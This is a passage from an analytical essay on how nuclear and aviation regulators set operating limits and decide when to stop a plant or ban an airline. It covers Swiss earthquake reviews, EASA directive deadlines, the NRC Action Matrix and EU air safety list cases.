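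Swissinfo's *Atomic facilities able to resist major tremors* reported that all the Swiss plants had shown they could cool their reactors and spent-fuel pools after a 10,000-year earthquake and any flood it caused, while staying well within the radiation limit. The four reactors at Beznau, Leibstadt and Gösgen also passed the flood review, but Swissinfo reported that the Mühleberg plant, near Bern, could return to the grid only after an upgrade to the cooling system that drew water from the River Aare.

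ENSI's *Action Plan Fukushima 2014* found that the other plants met the basic legal requirements but still called for substantial upgrades, including a second source of cooling that could withstand floods and earthquakes. ENSI had said earlier that such work might take several years, according to World Nuclear News' *Improvements required after Swiss review*. A plant can therefore be safe enough to run and still have to improve, because Swiss law treats these as separate decisions.

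In 2016 ENSI asked for new proofs because estimates of the earthquake hazard had changed. ENSI's *Leibstadt and Beznau nuclear power plants can withstand infrequent severe earthquakes* (2024) describes work done in stages, starting with updates of the older proofs by the end of 2018 and risk calculations by the middle of 2019. The favourable result for these two plants came eight years after ENSI's request. If it had been unfavourable, the plants would have had permission to run for most of a decade with too little protection.

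### How high should the dose limit be?

People in Switzerland also disagreed about the 100 mSv limit. The radiation rules allowed doses of up to 1 mSv for accidents expected once every 100 to 10,000 years, and up to 100 mSv for those expected once every 10,000 to a million years. An earthquake expected exactly once every 10,000 years fell into both groups. Notes from the Bundesamt für Energie mention a case before the Federal Administrative Court over which limit applied.

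The government settled the question with an amendment that took effect in February 2019 and confirmed 100 mSv. Under the amendment, an operator whose plant fails the stricter test, which allows 1 mSv after a 1,000-year earthquake, must still upgrade the plant but no longer has to take it out of service at once.

Strahlentelex, a German newsletter on radiation, reported critics' objection that this raised the shutdown threshold a hundredfold and made it harder for courts to control the regulator. The Bundesamt für Energie argued that the change only wrote down what ENSI had been doing for years, and that it would be disproportionate to stop a reactor over a calculated dose lower than natural background radiation. ENSI's practice may have stayed the same, but the legal duty to stop a reactor became narrower, by the energy office's own account.

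### Aircraft defects and the time allowed to fix them

Aviation regulators often have to deal with a defect in hundreds of aircraft at once. Grounding them all is expensive and disruptive, but doing nothing may be deadly, so regulators usually set a deadline for addressing the defect.

The process starts with a finding that an aircraft is unsafe. Regulators certify an aircraft partly on predictions, such as how fast its metal will fatigue or how often a component will fail, and experience in service can prove those predictions wrong. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* says that when a system component fails on a certified aircraft, engineers should assume an unsafe condition unless they can show that the aircraft still meets its safety objectives.

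If other aircraft are likely to develop the same problem, the regulator must issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair their aircraft. Under the CAA's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives*, the company that holds the design approval must propose the remedy.

European and British guidance, GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), then helps the regulator decide how long owners may take. Engineers first look for anything that would reduce the risk immediately, such as extra inspections or a ban on certain routes. They work out which aircraft remain at risk and make a cautious estimate of how often the defect would destroy one. The guidance converts that rate into a time. Three rows of its table are enough to show the pattern:

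| Estimated catastrophes per flight hour | Average time allowed | Calendar equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 1,500 flight hours | 6 months |
| 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | 150 flight hours | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 15 flight hours | Return to base |

Each row multiplies out to the same total, so the table amounts to a simple formula:

time allowed in flight hours = 0.00015 ÷ estimated catastrophes per flight hour

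An average affected aircraft is allowed to carry an extra 0.00015 chance of catastrophe while it waits for repair. The general target for large aeroplanes is at most one catastrophe from technical causes in 10 million flight hours. An airliner that flew 60,000 hours at that rate would have a lifetime risk of 0.006, so each defect is allowed to add 2.5% to that risk. Ten such defects over the aircraft's life would add 25%.

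Suppose airlines report three failures of a part that moves the wing flaps in 600,000 flight hours, or five per million hours. Engineers judge that one failure in ten would destroy the aircraft. The estimated rate is then 0.5 catastrophes per million hours:

0.00015 ÷ 0.0000005 = 300 flight hours

An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would use up 300 hours in about five weeks. If a quick inspection could find four out of five failing parts in advance, the remaining risk would be one fifth as large, and owners would have 1,500 hours to make the permanent repair.

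Suppose that every failure would destroy the aircraft. The rate becomes five per million hours, and the formula gives a limit of 30 hours. But when the rate is above two per million hours, the guidance allows only specially authorised flights, such as one to a repair base, so the aircraft would have to stop carrying passengers. The time limits are maximums, and the guidance is not meant to excuse a slow repair when a faster one is practical.

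The size of the allowance is a policy choice. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, an engineering presentation on the same guidance, uses 0.000075, which would halve all the times in the table.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out how to calculate the risk from a defect in large airliners. FAA staff applied this method to the Boeing 737 MAX between its two fatal crashes. In the process described in FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), staff make a rough assessment and consider immediate action before they do the full risk analysis, which then goes to a review board. This order makes sense when the risk from a few more days of flying could matter more than a better estimate.

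### Flying with known faults

Aircraft often develop minor faults, and airlines deal with most of them through a minimum equipment list, which sets out the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs and the conditions that apply. The regulator approves a master list for each aircraft type, and each airline writes its own, which must be at least as strict.

An airliner may leave with some equipment out of order if its minimum equipment list allows it. For example, an airliner with one of its two air-conditioning units out of order may typically leave if it stays at a lower altitude. The list also sets a repair deadline, commonly 3, 10 or 120 days depending on the item. If a fault affects airworthiness and is not on the list, the aircraft stays on the ground. The pilot may also refuse an aircraft that the list would allow to fly.

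Minimum equipment lists and limiting conditions for operation both allow a system to run for a fixed time with a known loss of robustness, provided enough protection remains. The main difference is that a pilot can check the list before take-off, when the aircraft is already in a safe state, whereas a reactor crew may discover a fault at full power and then have to shut the plant down safely.

### What the numbers depend on

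All of these limits assume that someone can measure how close the machine is to failure. That is reasonable for water pressure or wall thickness, but much less so for rare failures. Three events in 600,000 hours are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate. In the flap example, the formula gives a single deadline of 300 hours, but the correct deadline could be as short as 100 hours or as long as 1,450.

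The failure rate may also change as parts age. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* points out that the European guidance deals with random failures at a constant rate. Its example is an engine part with a typical life of 470 flight hours. On the figures given, the part's failure rate is about 14 times higher at 400 hours than at 100. If both engines have parts of the same age that fail independently, the risk of losing both at once rises about 190 times over the same interval. A time limit based on a fleet-wide average would give owners of the oldest parts far too much time to act.

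Some faults stay hidden until the equipment is needed. A broken fire detector causes no trouble on a normal flight, so the only evidence about it comes from occasional checks. The CAA advises engineers to estimate the rates of such faults conservatively. It also expects that faults in backup systems and fire protection will often lead to mandatory action, because it is hard to prove that these systems still meet their targets.

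A good measurement taken in the wrong place can miss damage. Swiss plants regularly test the steel containment for leaks, but the Bundesamt für Energie notes that these tests do not detect corrosion that thins the steel over a wide area, especially where it is fixed into concrete. The ordinance therefore sets a separate limit on wall thickness.

Limits also depend on honest data, and most of the data come from the operator. If airlines reported only half of their flap failures, the true rate would be twice the estimate and the right deadline would be half as long. A falsified wall measurement is worse, because it can prevent a stop altogether even when the limit is correct and legally binding.

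Someone therefore has to check the operator's work, and needs enough knowledge to notice what is missing from it. ENSI carries out more than 300 inspections a year, does its own analyses and monitors selected plant readings online. Yet a court, in a ruling excerpted by the legal database Omnilex, criticised ENSI for asking for too little by concentrating on proof that a plant would stay under 100 mSv in a 10,000-year earthquake. The court held that this proof did little to show whether the plant would meet the much lower dose limit for more frequent accidents, and that ENSI's duty of oversight could require it to demand proof of that as well.

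The need for competent checkers may soon grow in the United States. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed letting companies suggest alternatives to some of its fixed technical criteria. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the agency's reasoning that many of these numbers, for temperatures, pressures and doses, reflect what was known when it wrote them. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to put a final version before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

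Operating limits would remain, and the Code of Federal Regulations already requires them under the new framework for advanced reactors. But an alternative criterion is harder to review than a fixed one, because NRC staff would have to judge whether the company's analysis justified its number instead of comparing that number with one in the rules.

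## Shutting a reactor because the operator is no longer trusted

Technical limits depend on the operator's honesty, so the NRC has a separate rule for shutting a plant whose operator it no longer trusts. That rule is the last column of the Action Matrix, a table that sets how closely the NRC supervises each American reactor.

The NRC began using the matrix in 2000. Before that it kept a Watch List of poorly performing plants, which in January 1997 included 14 of the country's roughly 110 reactors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, the agency changed its system partly because a senator had threatened to cut its funding drastically.

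### Four colours and five columns

The matrix uses the findings of NRC inspectors and nearly two dozen performance indicators, which are statistics that operators report every quarter. Both cover seven areas of safety and security that the NRC calls cornerstones, such as emergency preparedness and the barriers that hold radioactivity in.

Each finding or indicator gets a colour. In the May 2026 edition of the NRC's manual, Green means very low safety significance, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. For equipment faults, the agency has long based the colour on a risk calculation. A fault is White if it adds at least one in a million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, Yellow if at least one in 100,000, and Red if at least one in 10,000.

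The colours then determine the column:

| Column | What puts a plant there (2026) | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Everything Green, apart from any White findings the operator identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2. Regulatory Response | Any number of other White results | Extra inspection of the causes and the repairs |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow | Deeper inspection, including how far the problem extends and whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
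| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Broad inspection of the plant and its safety culture, and a letter setting out what the operator must do to leave the column |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Shutdown order |

The NRC examines management more closely with each column. In Column 2, inspectors mostly check the operator's own account of what went wrong. By Column 4, the NRC expects the operator to explain its plans to the agency's commissioners, normally within six months, and to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture. The NRC can also order a shutdown then, but the letter is the only formal action it has to take.

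A plant leaves Column 4 only after inspectors confirm that it has done what the letter requires, even if it has no open findings. The NRC requires this because real improvement at such a plant usually takes longer than several quarters.

This process is slow because a finding may take months to receive its final colour. The NRC then backdates the plant's column to the quarter in which inspectors presented the problem, but the extra inspections still come late. The matrix is therefore a poor tool for emergencies. In those cases the NRC can still use its ordinary legal power to act at once, whatever column a plant is in.

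### How the thresholds changed after 2023

The 2026 edition made it harder for minor findings to move a plant into a worse column. These examples compare it with the NRC's May 2023 edition. NRC inspectors made the findings, except where noted in the table.

| Findings open at the same time | Column in 2023 | Column in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One White that the operator identified itself | 2 | 1 |
| Three Whites in one cornerstone | 3 | 2 |
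| Three Whites in each of two cornerstones | 4 | 2 |
| One Yellow and one White, both open for 18 months | 4 | 3 |
| One Red | 4 | 4 |

The descriptions of the colours also became milder. White had meant "low-to-moderate" significance and Yellow "substantial". The test for Column 5 did not change.

The proposal came from the NRC's staff. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas (2025) argued that each White finding reflects a limited risk and should get its own response, and that several should not add up to something worse. No plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015, so she expected the change to make little difference in practice. She also conceded that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 for too long, and that the NRC would lose an automatic check on whether a poor safety culture was causing them.

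Two commissioners objected. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, suggesting that if no plant had collected enough Whites since 2015, the threshold might be working. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, called the change premature. Disregarding the Whites that operators identify themselves would already leave fewer to count, and he thought three of the remaining Whites might then be a good sign of decline. The Commission still approved the change in January, as its secretary recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026).

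I think the objectors had the better argument. Small risks add up. Three equipment faults that each add 5 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage together add 15 in a million, which would be a Yellow if it came from one fault. More importantly, several unrelated minor faults are evidence about the people who let them happen. NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2017) explained that the agency kept every finding open for at least four quarters partly so that findings could accumulate and reveal "more pervasive and significant performance problems". The agency dropped the four-quarter minimum in 2023 and stopped adding up Whites in 2026.

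Gavrilas wrote in the staff paper that the criteria for Column 4 would stay the same, but the 2026 edition removed the rule that moved a plant there for leaving a cornerstone degraded for more than five quarters while other problems were open. Long delay was one of the few measurable signs of weak management in the matrix, and it no longer moves a plant to a worse column by itself.

The NRC still counts findings that point to poor human performance or a failure to fix problems, but the counts do not move a plant between columns. They do seem to be informative. Gavrilas cited a 2023 review that found plants whose counts exceeded the thresholds were at least twice as likely as others to fall out of Column 1 within the next year. Yet since 2015, only two plants had received a formal "cross-cutting issue", the most serious result of these counts. The Commission has asked its staff to re-examine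 the thresholds.

In a September letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms, including those to reactor oversight. Marzano had raised much the same worry a year earlier.

### The test for Column 5

The NRC puts a plant in Column 5 only if it concludes that it lacks reasonable assurance that the operator "can or will" run the plant in a way that protects public health and safety. No number of Yellow or Red findings is enough without that conclusion. "Can" refers to the operator's competence, and "will" to whether it intends to follow the rules. A skilled company that deceives its inspectors could fail the test, and so could an honest one that has lost control of its maintenance.

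The NRC gives three examples of unacceptable performance, and they are not meant to be a complete list.

1. The operator commits multiple escalated violations, meaning those serious enough for stronger enforcement, of its licence, its technical specifications, regulations or orders. One violation may be an accident. Several suggest that the operator cannot or will not obey.
2. The NRC loses confidence that the operator can maintain and run the plant within its design basis, the set of conditions and requirements that engineers designed it to meet. The evidence might be several significant cases in which the plant was outside that basis because of unsuitable modifications, missing design information or the lack of an effective programme for correcting faults.
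3. Management controls repeatedly fail to stop earlier serious problems from happening again.

The second example comes closest to joint failure. Inspectors first find a physical problem, such as a valve that no longer matches the design in the safety analysis, and then ask why nobody at the company knew. The faulty valve is evidence of weak robustness, and the missing knowledge is evidence of weak oversight. The NRC needs several such cases before it treats them as a pattern. The third example starts with management but also requires evidence from the plant, because nobody can tell that the controls failed until a problem comes back.

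The NRC must issue a shutdown order once it decides that a plant's performance is unacceptable, but it has discretion over that decision. For plants in Column 4, the 2017 guidance requires officials to consider the question every quarter, though they can keep finding performance acceptable. An agency that fears the consequences of an order can therefore avoid issuing one by continuing to find that its assurance is reasonable, even if only barely.

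### From one finding to a shutdown order

Imagine a plant whose owner has been cutting its maintenance staff. In February, NRC inspectors discover that mechanics have fitted the wrong seals to an emergency pump. The NRC rates the finding White and moves the plant to Column 2. The company blames one careless mechanic and retrains him. Inspectors accept the explanation and close the finding.

In October, a second emergency pump fails a test because it has the same wrong seals. The pump had been unreliable for most of a year, so this finding is Yellow, and the plant moves to Column 3. The deeper inspection shows that the purchasing department had ordered the wrong part for years and that supervisors had discouraged mechanics from complaining about it.

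The following March, with that Yellow finding still open, inspectors find that a backup diesel generator would have stopped after an hour in an emergency. This second Yellow finding puts the plant in Column 4. The company's executives meet the commissioners, and outside assessors interview the workforce. The company promises to check every safety pump by the autumn, and the NRC records the promise in a letter.

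In November, inspectors open a pump that the company has recorded as checked. It has the wrong seals, and the mechanic named on the form was on holiday on the day of the recorded check. The inspectors find four more false records. Senior NRC officials conclude that management controls have failed to prevent a known problem from recurring and that they can no longer rely on what the company tells them. The plant is now in Column 5, and the NRC orders it to shut down.

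The last bad pump was no more dangerous than the first, and the technical limits might have given the company three days to repair a single pump that was out of service. But by November the seals had become evidence about every pump whose records the same managers had signed, rather than about one pump, as in February.

If the second and third findings had been White, the 2026 rules would have left the plant in Column 2. The NRC could still have issued an order because of the false records, since it expects but does not require a plant to pass through Column 4 before Column 5. But inspectors would have been less likely to find those records, because nobody would have had to promise the checks.

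### Has any plant entered Column 5?

The NRC has apparently never placed a reactor in Column 5 of the matrix. The nearest cases are Davis-Besse in Ohio and Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* (Lochbaum, 2015), a review of the matrix's first 14 years, lists each as having spent three years in Column 5, but explains that this was the UCS's own way of counting. The NRC had placed both under Manual Chapter 0350, its separate process for supervising plants that are already shut down with serious problems.

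No plant has entered even Column 4 or the 0350 process since 2019, according to *Proposed Suspension of Some Staff Self-Assessment Activities* (Gavrilas, 2025). *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reported that five of the country's 95 reactors were in Column 2 in the 2025 ratings and the rest were in Column 1.

The 0350 process helps explain why Column 5 is empty. In one of the manual's hypothetical cases, a plant with serious problems shuts down voluntarily, and the NRC takes control of its restart without declaring its performance unacceptable. In another, the plant also shuts down voluntarily, but the NRC finds that it meets the Column 5 test and orders the shutdown anyway. The reactor is shut down either way, so both sides have reason to prefer the first course. The company avoids a public finding that it can't be trusted, and the NRC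 doesn't have to defend one.

Because the column is empty, there is no record of how the NRC would apply the test. An operator in Column 4 cannot look up a past case to see how much further its performance could decline before the agency stopped trusting it. The rule may still be useful, because companies may shut down voluntarily when they can see an order coming.

### Plants that stay in the poor columns

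Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist who worked for the UCS, compared the ratings of individual reactors over the first 56 quarters. The average reactor spent 44 of those quarters in Column 1, and three reactors never left it. Point Beach Unit 1 in Wisconsin spent 16 quarters, or four years, in Column 4, one step away from a mandatory shutdown.

Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) gives a longer version of the record, covering 106 reactors from late 2000 to the end of 2023. The average column was 1.22, and Fort Calhoun had the worst average, at 2.28.

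*The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, UCS's review of the first decade, complained that 20 reactors had spent at least 40% of the time outside Column 1, including Oconee Unit 1 in South Carolina, which had spent more than two thirds of the decade outside it. The review argued that good oversight should detect poor performance early and get it corrected quickly, and that the NRC was failing at the second.

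The group did give the agency credit for Palo Verde in Arizona. When the plant's ratings began to fall, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. Extra inspections found more such events, the ratings fell further, and the owner eventually replaced the senior managers. Their successors stopped defending the plant's performance and improved it. The matrix worked without a shutdown order, but only after a long argument about whether there was a problem.

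A more serious charge was that the NRC adjusted ratings to suit the number of inspectors it had. The UCS noted that each of the agency's four regions averaged five or six reactors outside Column 1, as if that were the number its staff could handle. It also reported that, according to NRC insiders, managers had changed a proposed Yellow finding to Green when no inspectors were free for the follow-up. The UCS called the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. The regional pattern is especially weak evidence, because 19% to 25% of each region's reactors were outside Column 1, as one would also expect if plants performed about equally well across the country.

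But the group was right that the ratings depend almost entirely on inspectors. It cited a 2006 government audit that found the operators' own performance indicators were Green more than 99% of the time. If inspectors look less often, a plant's rating will tend to improve, whatever its condition. Davis-Besse was among the NRC's top-rated plants when workers found a football-sized hole in the lid of its reactor vessel.

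I found no direct reply from the NRC to these criticisms. Its policy of keeping plants in Column 4 until improvements have lasted partly answers the complaint about lingering, since a quick exit might only mean that the agency had stopped looking. Gavrilas also defended the process in general, saying that reviews from inside and outside the agency had consistently found it effective and that only two plants had entered Column 3 since 2016. That low number could reflect either a real improvement in the industry or less thorough inspections, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

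Lochbaum put most of the blame on the owners. In his 2015 review, he compared the NRC to a teacher sending home report cards and asked why company directors put up with such bad grades.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

The NRC had shut a plant over its operators' conduct long before the matrix existed. In late March 1987, it learned that control-room staff at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty. Investigators concluded that operators had slept or been otherwise inattentive for at least five months, especially on night shifts, and that their shift managers knew or should have known.

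On 31 March, about a week after receiving the allegation, the NRC ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down the one reactor that was running; the other was already down for refuelling. As in Column 5, the reason was that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

Peach Bottom was close to a joint failure of robustness and oversight, even though no pump had failed and no pressure had crossed a limit. A reactor's robustness depends partly on operators being awake to respond to an alarm, and operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. Their managers were part of the oversight that should have corrected this, but they tolerated it. Replacing one crew could not fix the problem, so the company changed its senior leadership and retrained its operators. The first reactor did not restart until the spring of 1989.

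The case also shows how quickly the NRC can act when the evidence is simple. Anyone can understand why a control-room crew should not be asleep, whereas engineers may need months to judge whether a plant has drifted from its design.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021 to 2026

Japan's best-known order of this kind concerned security at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant on the west coast that is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also owned Fukushima Daiichi, so the company's trustworthiness was already in question.

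In September 2020, a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The company later disclosed that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order at several places on the site. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan had created after the Fukushima accident to replace a discredited predecessor, found the substitute measures inadequate.

The authority had recently adopted an inspection system modelled on the American one, with similar colours and categories. It rated the security failures Red in March 2021, which put the plant in the fourth category. In April it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the site. All seven reactors were already idle, but the order prevented TEPCO from loading fuel and so blocked the restart of Unit 7, which had already passed the authority's safety review.

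The order would stay in force until the plant returned to the first category, routine supervision, which was an unusually clear condition for restart. An American plant, by contrast, can leave Column 4 by completing the tasks in its letter, and then moves to whichever column its other findings require. TEPCO's condition still depended on judgment, because inspectors had to decide whether the company's improvements would last.

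The authority lifted the order on 27 December 2023, after more than two and a half years. It also reviewed whether TEPCO was fit to operate a nuclear plant, and found no reason to change its earlier conclusion that the company was. The governor of Niigata, the prefecture where the plant stands, did not approve a restart until November 2025.

On 21 January 2026, TEPCO started up Unit 6, the first reactor it had restarted since the Fukushima accident. The company halted it within days because of an alarm in the equipment that moves the control rods, and started it again on 9 February. This time the cause was a technical fault, which the company dealt with in less than three weeks.

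## When the regulator is part of the failure

The NRC's rule for an untrustworthy operator works only if the NRC is doing its own job. Aviation has a rule that also covers a failing regulator, and it is the nearest thing in force to a joint-failure rule. Under Regulation 2111/2005, the European Union can ban an airline because it is unsafe, because its managers can't or won't fix the faults, or because the authority that certified it can't or won't make them do so.

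### Three grounds for a ban

An annex to the regulation, last amended in 2023, lists the evidence that officials should weigh:

1. **Verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at the airline.** This can come from European inspectors who check foreign aircraft parked at airports, from accidents that point to hidden weaknesses, or from another country's ban. It can also come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which authorises foreign airlines to fly to the EU commercially.
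2. **The airline's inability or unwillingness to fix them.** Signs include late or evasive answers to safety questions and an inadequate plan for correcting the faults.
3. **The authorities' inability or unwillingness to act.** Officials look at ICAO's audits, at whether the authority cooperates with European questions, and at whether other countries have turned away airlines it oversees. They also ask whether the airline holds a certificate from a country other than the one where it mainly does business.

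The deficiencies are mostly evidence about robustness, and the other two grounds concern oversight inside and outside the airline. The wording about ability and willingness resembles the NRC's test of whether an operator "can or will" protect the public. An honest authority that cannot afford inspectors may put passengers at as much risk as a corrupt one.

The European Commission makes the decision with advice from the EU Air Safety Committee, a group of experts from the member states. The Commission can ban an airline completely or restrict it. Iran Air, for example, may fly to Europe only with certain aircraft.

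When the European Commission bans all of a country's airlines because the national authority fails the test, the ban covers even airlines whose names the Commission does not know, according to its guide to the list. An airline's certificate is a regulator's assurance that the airline is safe, so if it is worthless for one airline, it may be worthless for all of them. The Commission can still exempt an airline that proves it is safe, as it has done for two in Angola.

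A banned airline can also keep selling seats to Europe by hiring an aircraft and crew from an airline that is not banned. The aircraft may even carry the banned airline's colours. This arrangement makes sense because a different airline, overseen by a different regulator, is responsible for the flying.

### Hearings and emergencies

Before a ban, the airline can read the documents in its case, reply in writing and speak to the committee. These hearings protect the airline and can also produce evidence. When the committee heard Blue Wing Airlines of Suriname in May 2025, the company sent its European sales representative and a lawyer, who could not answer questions about the faults inspectors had found.

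The ordinary procedure is slow. Inspectors finished their visit to Suriname on 28 February 2025, and the ban on all the country's airlines took effect about 14 weeks later. In urgent cases, any member state can immediately ban an airline from its own territory, but must then ask the Commission to consider an EU-wide ban. If national measures do not deal with an evident and serious risk, the Commission can impose a provisional ban by itself. It then has at most 10 working days to consult the committee and decide whether to keep the ban.

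In its review of the first three years, the European Commission reported that member states had used their emergency power 10 times by late 2009 and that it had never used its own. The Commission also gave every airline a hearing before banning it, although the rules allowed it to skip the hearing in an emergency.

### Is one ground enough?

As written, the rule requires only one criterion to be met, but individual decisions often cite more than one. The table compares an airline from the first list, published in March 2006, with two recent cases.

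| Evidence | BGB Air, Kazakhstan (2006) | All airlines of Suriname (2025) | Air Express Algeria (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deficiencies | Italian inspectors found serious faults when they checked an aircraft | Unusable parts stored with good ones, tools with expired calibration, untrained maintenance staff | No verifiable evidence of a training programme for flight crews |
| The airline's response | Its own safety checklist did not match what the inspectors found, and it showed no adequate plan for repairs | The same faults recurred for years | Eight other findings stayed open because the airline had not properly analysed their causes |
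| The regulator's response | Kazakhstan's authorities did not answer Italy's letters | The regulator recorded the faults and let the airlines keep flying | An ICAO audit found serious failings, and the regulator had put only 12% of its planned corrections into effect |
| Result | Ban on one airline | Ban on every airline | Ban on one airline |

Suriname is the clearest case of joint failure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025) describes visits to three airlines, none of which had a working safety management system. The national authority had found many of the faults itself, but it lacked the money to keep training its inspectors, and the law gave them no power to enter facilities or see documents. ICAO had pointed out the legal problem in 2009. The Commission concluded that the airlines could not keep their operations safe and that the authority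 could not make them comply.

However, the formal reason for extending the ban to the whole country was the authority's weakness alone. Inspectors had visited three of the eight airlines that the Commission later listed, and EASA had audited a fourth, but nobody had visited the other four. In Tanzania, which the Commission banned at the same time, inspectors had visited only two airlines, but the ban covered more than 30 operators. One of the two, Precision Air, had satisfactory maintenance but serious gaps in its pilot training.

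Algeria shows that a failing regulator does not automatically lead to a national ban. At the hearing, Algeria's authority told the committee that Air Express Algeria had corrected every fault but one, but the airline then said its corrections would take until the end of 2026. The European Commission treated this contradiction as damaging to the authority's credibility in *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026), the Polish text of the decision. It nevertheless banned only that airline and asked member states to inspect other Algerian aircraft more often.

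The rule therefore permits a ban on one ground without requiring it, because under the annex officials must decide each case on its merits. This discretion lets the Commission spare good airlines with weak regulators. It also makes the rule less predictable, because Algeria's authority cannot tell from the regulation how much worse its record would have to get before all Algerian airlines were banned from Europe.

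### Getting off the list

An airline can leave the list only if it has corrected the deficiencies that put it there and no other ground for a ban remains. The regulation suggests seven kinds of evidence, four of which concern the national authority's work, such as whether it has recertified its airlines and can enforce its rules.

The European Commission banned Armenia's airlines in 2020, and inspectors returned in September 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) records that they found satisfactory maintenance at both airlines they visited, but both still had gaps in their operating manuals and safety management. The bigger problem was Armenia's aviation authority. It said it had dealt with 31 of the inspectors' 58 observations, but the Commission could not confirm this because the authority had relied on its own judgment rather than on evidence. It was also unclear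 who could ground an unsafe aircraft if the authority's chair and deputy chair were both away. The Commission refused Armenia's proposal to lift the ban and monitor its airlines for a set period.

Kyrgyzstan succeeded after almost 20 years. Its authority resumed contact with the Commission in 2023, doubled its technical staff in several fields and prepared new aviation laws. Before sending inspectors, the Commission also wanted the number of airlines to match what the authority could oversee. The December 2025 list named 16 Kyrgyz airlines. By June 2026, the authority had suspended five certificates and seven remained active, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The Commission then lifted the ban. Evidently, a regulator can restore oversight by supervising fewer companies as well as by hiring more inspectors.

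An airline can come under scrutiny again after leaving the list. TAAG Angola Airlines left it in 2019, but in April 2025 EASA threatened to suspend the airline's authorisation because of serious unresolved faults. That June, the agency accepted a plan to correct them. When its auditors returned in April 2026, they closed the most serious finding and made 12 new ones. By then, the Commission had said it might reconsider its 2019 decision.

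### Have the bans made flying safer?

*These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe* (Suleiman, 2026) reports that the list banned 154 airlines after the June 2026 update. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considered inadequate, 22 were Russian, and six were individual cases. The total is a poor measure of how many passengers the bans affect, since it includes, for example, Tanzanian companies that offer hot-air balloon rides to tourists.

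In its review of the first three years, the European Commission called the list "a success story from every angle" and gave some plausible examples. Several governments had suspended or restricted their own airlines after seeing the Commission's evidence, which made a ban unnecessary. Other airlines had closed, in many cases as a direct result of a ban. These changes probably stopped some dangerous flights, but the review did not compare accident rates before and after bans, or between banned airlines and similar airlines that were not banned. Even a fall in accidents at airlines that left the list would be hard to interpret, because the Commission takes airlines off the list only after it sees them improve.

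Suriname is evidence that pressure can fail. Blue Wing had been on the list since 2010, yet inspectors in 2025 found the same problems at the authority that ICAO had identified in 2009 and 2012.

The list may also protect passengers by warning them. In a survey described in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12% of travellers check the list before flying, so many would have to learn of a ban some other way.

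Critics often object that the bans fall mainly on poor countries. Most of the 16 countries are poor, and 12 are in Africa. In 2010, the African Airlines Association complained that the list had undermined confidence in African aviation and mainly helped European airlines, which already dominated routes to the continent. European governments also supply the committee's experts, but handle faults at their own airlines through ordinary enforcement.

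The pattern alone does not prove bias, because the rule tests whether an authority has enough trained inspectors, and a poor country is less likely to be able to pay for them. Wealth and experience are also no protection, as the Commission showed when it imposed the Russian bans in 2022 after Russia's authority let airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates of airworthiness. But the critics are right that a well-run airline in a poor country loses customers because its government has not funded an inspectorate. The airline may have no way to change that. The EU offers such countries technical help, which seems the fairest answer to the criticism, although Kyrgyzstan's long wait suggests that the help can take years to work.

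### How ICAO and the FAA rate other regulators

A significant safety concern from ICAO does not ground any airline, but others often use it as evidence. By the end of 2009, the EU had banned all airlines from countries where ICAO had found both a significant safety concern and a failure to put more than 75% of its standards into effect.

The FAA rates foreign aviation authorities rather than airlines. Category 1 means an authority meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually continue their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but can't add new ones. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, and its airlines kept flying to the United States throughout.

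The three systems can disagree. In 2015, ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand and the FAA moved the country to Category 2, but the EU banned no Thai airline. The FAA's downgrade was a compromise between doing nothing and imposing a ban, because it limited the growth of the risk but left the existing risk in place. Being good at rating other countries does not guarantee good oversight at home. The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees.

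### Japan's regulators before Fukushima

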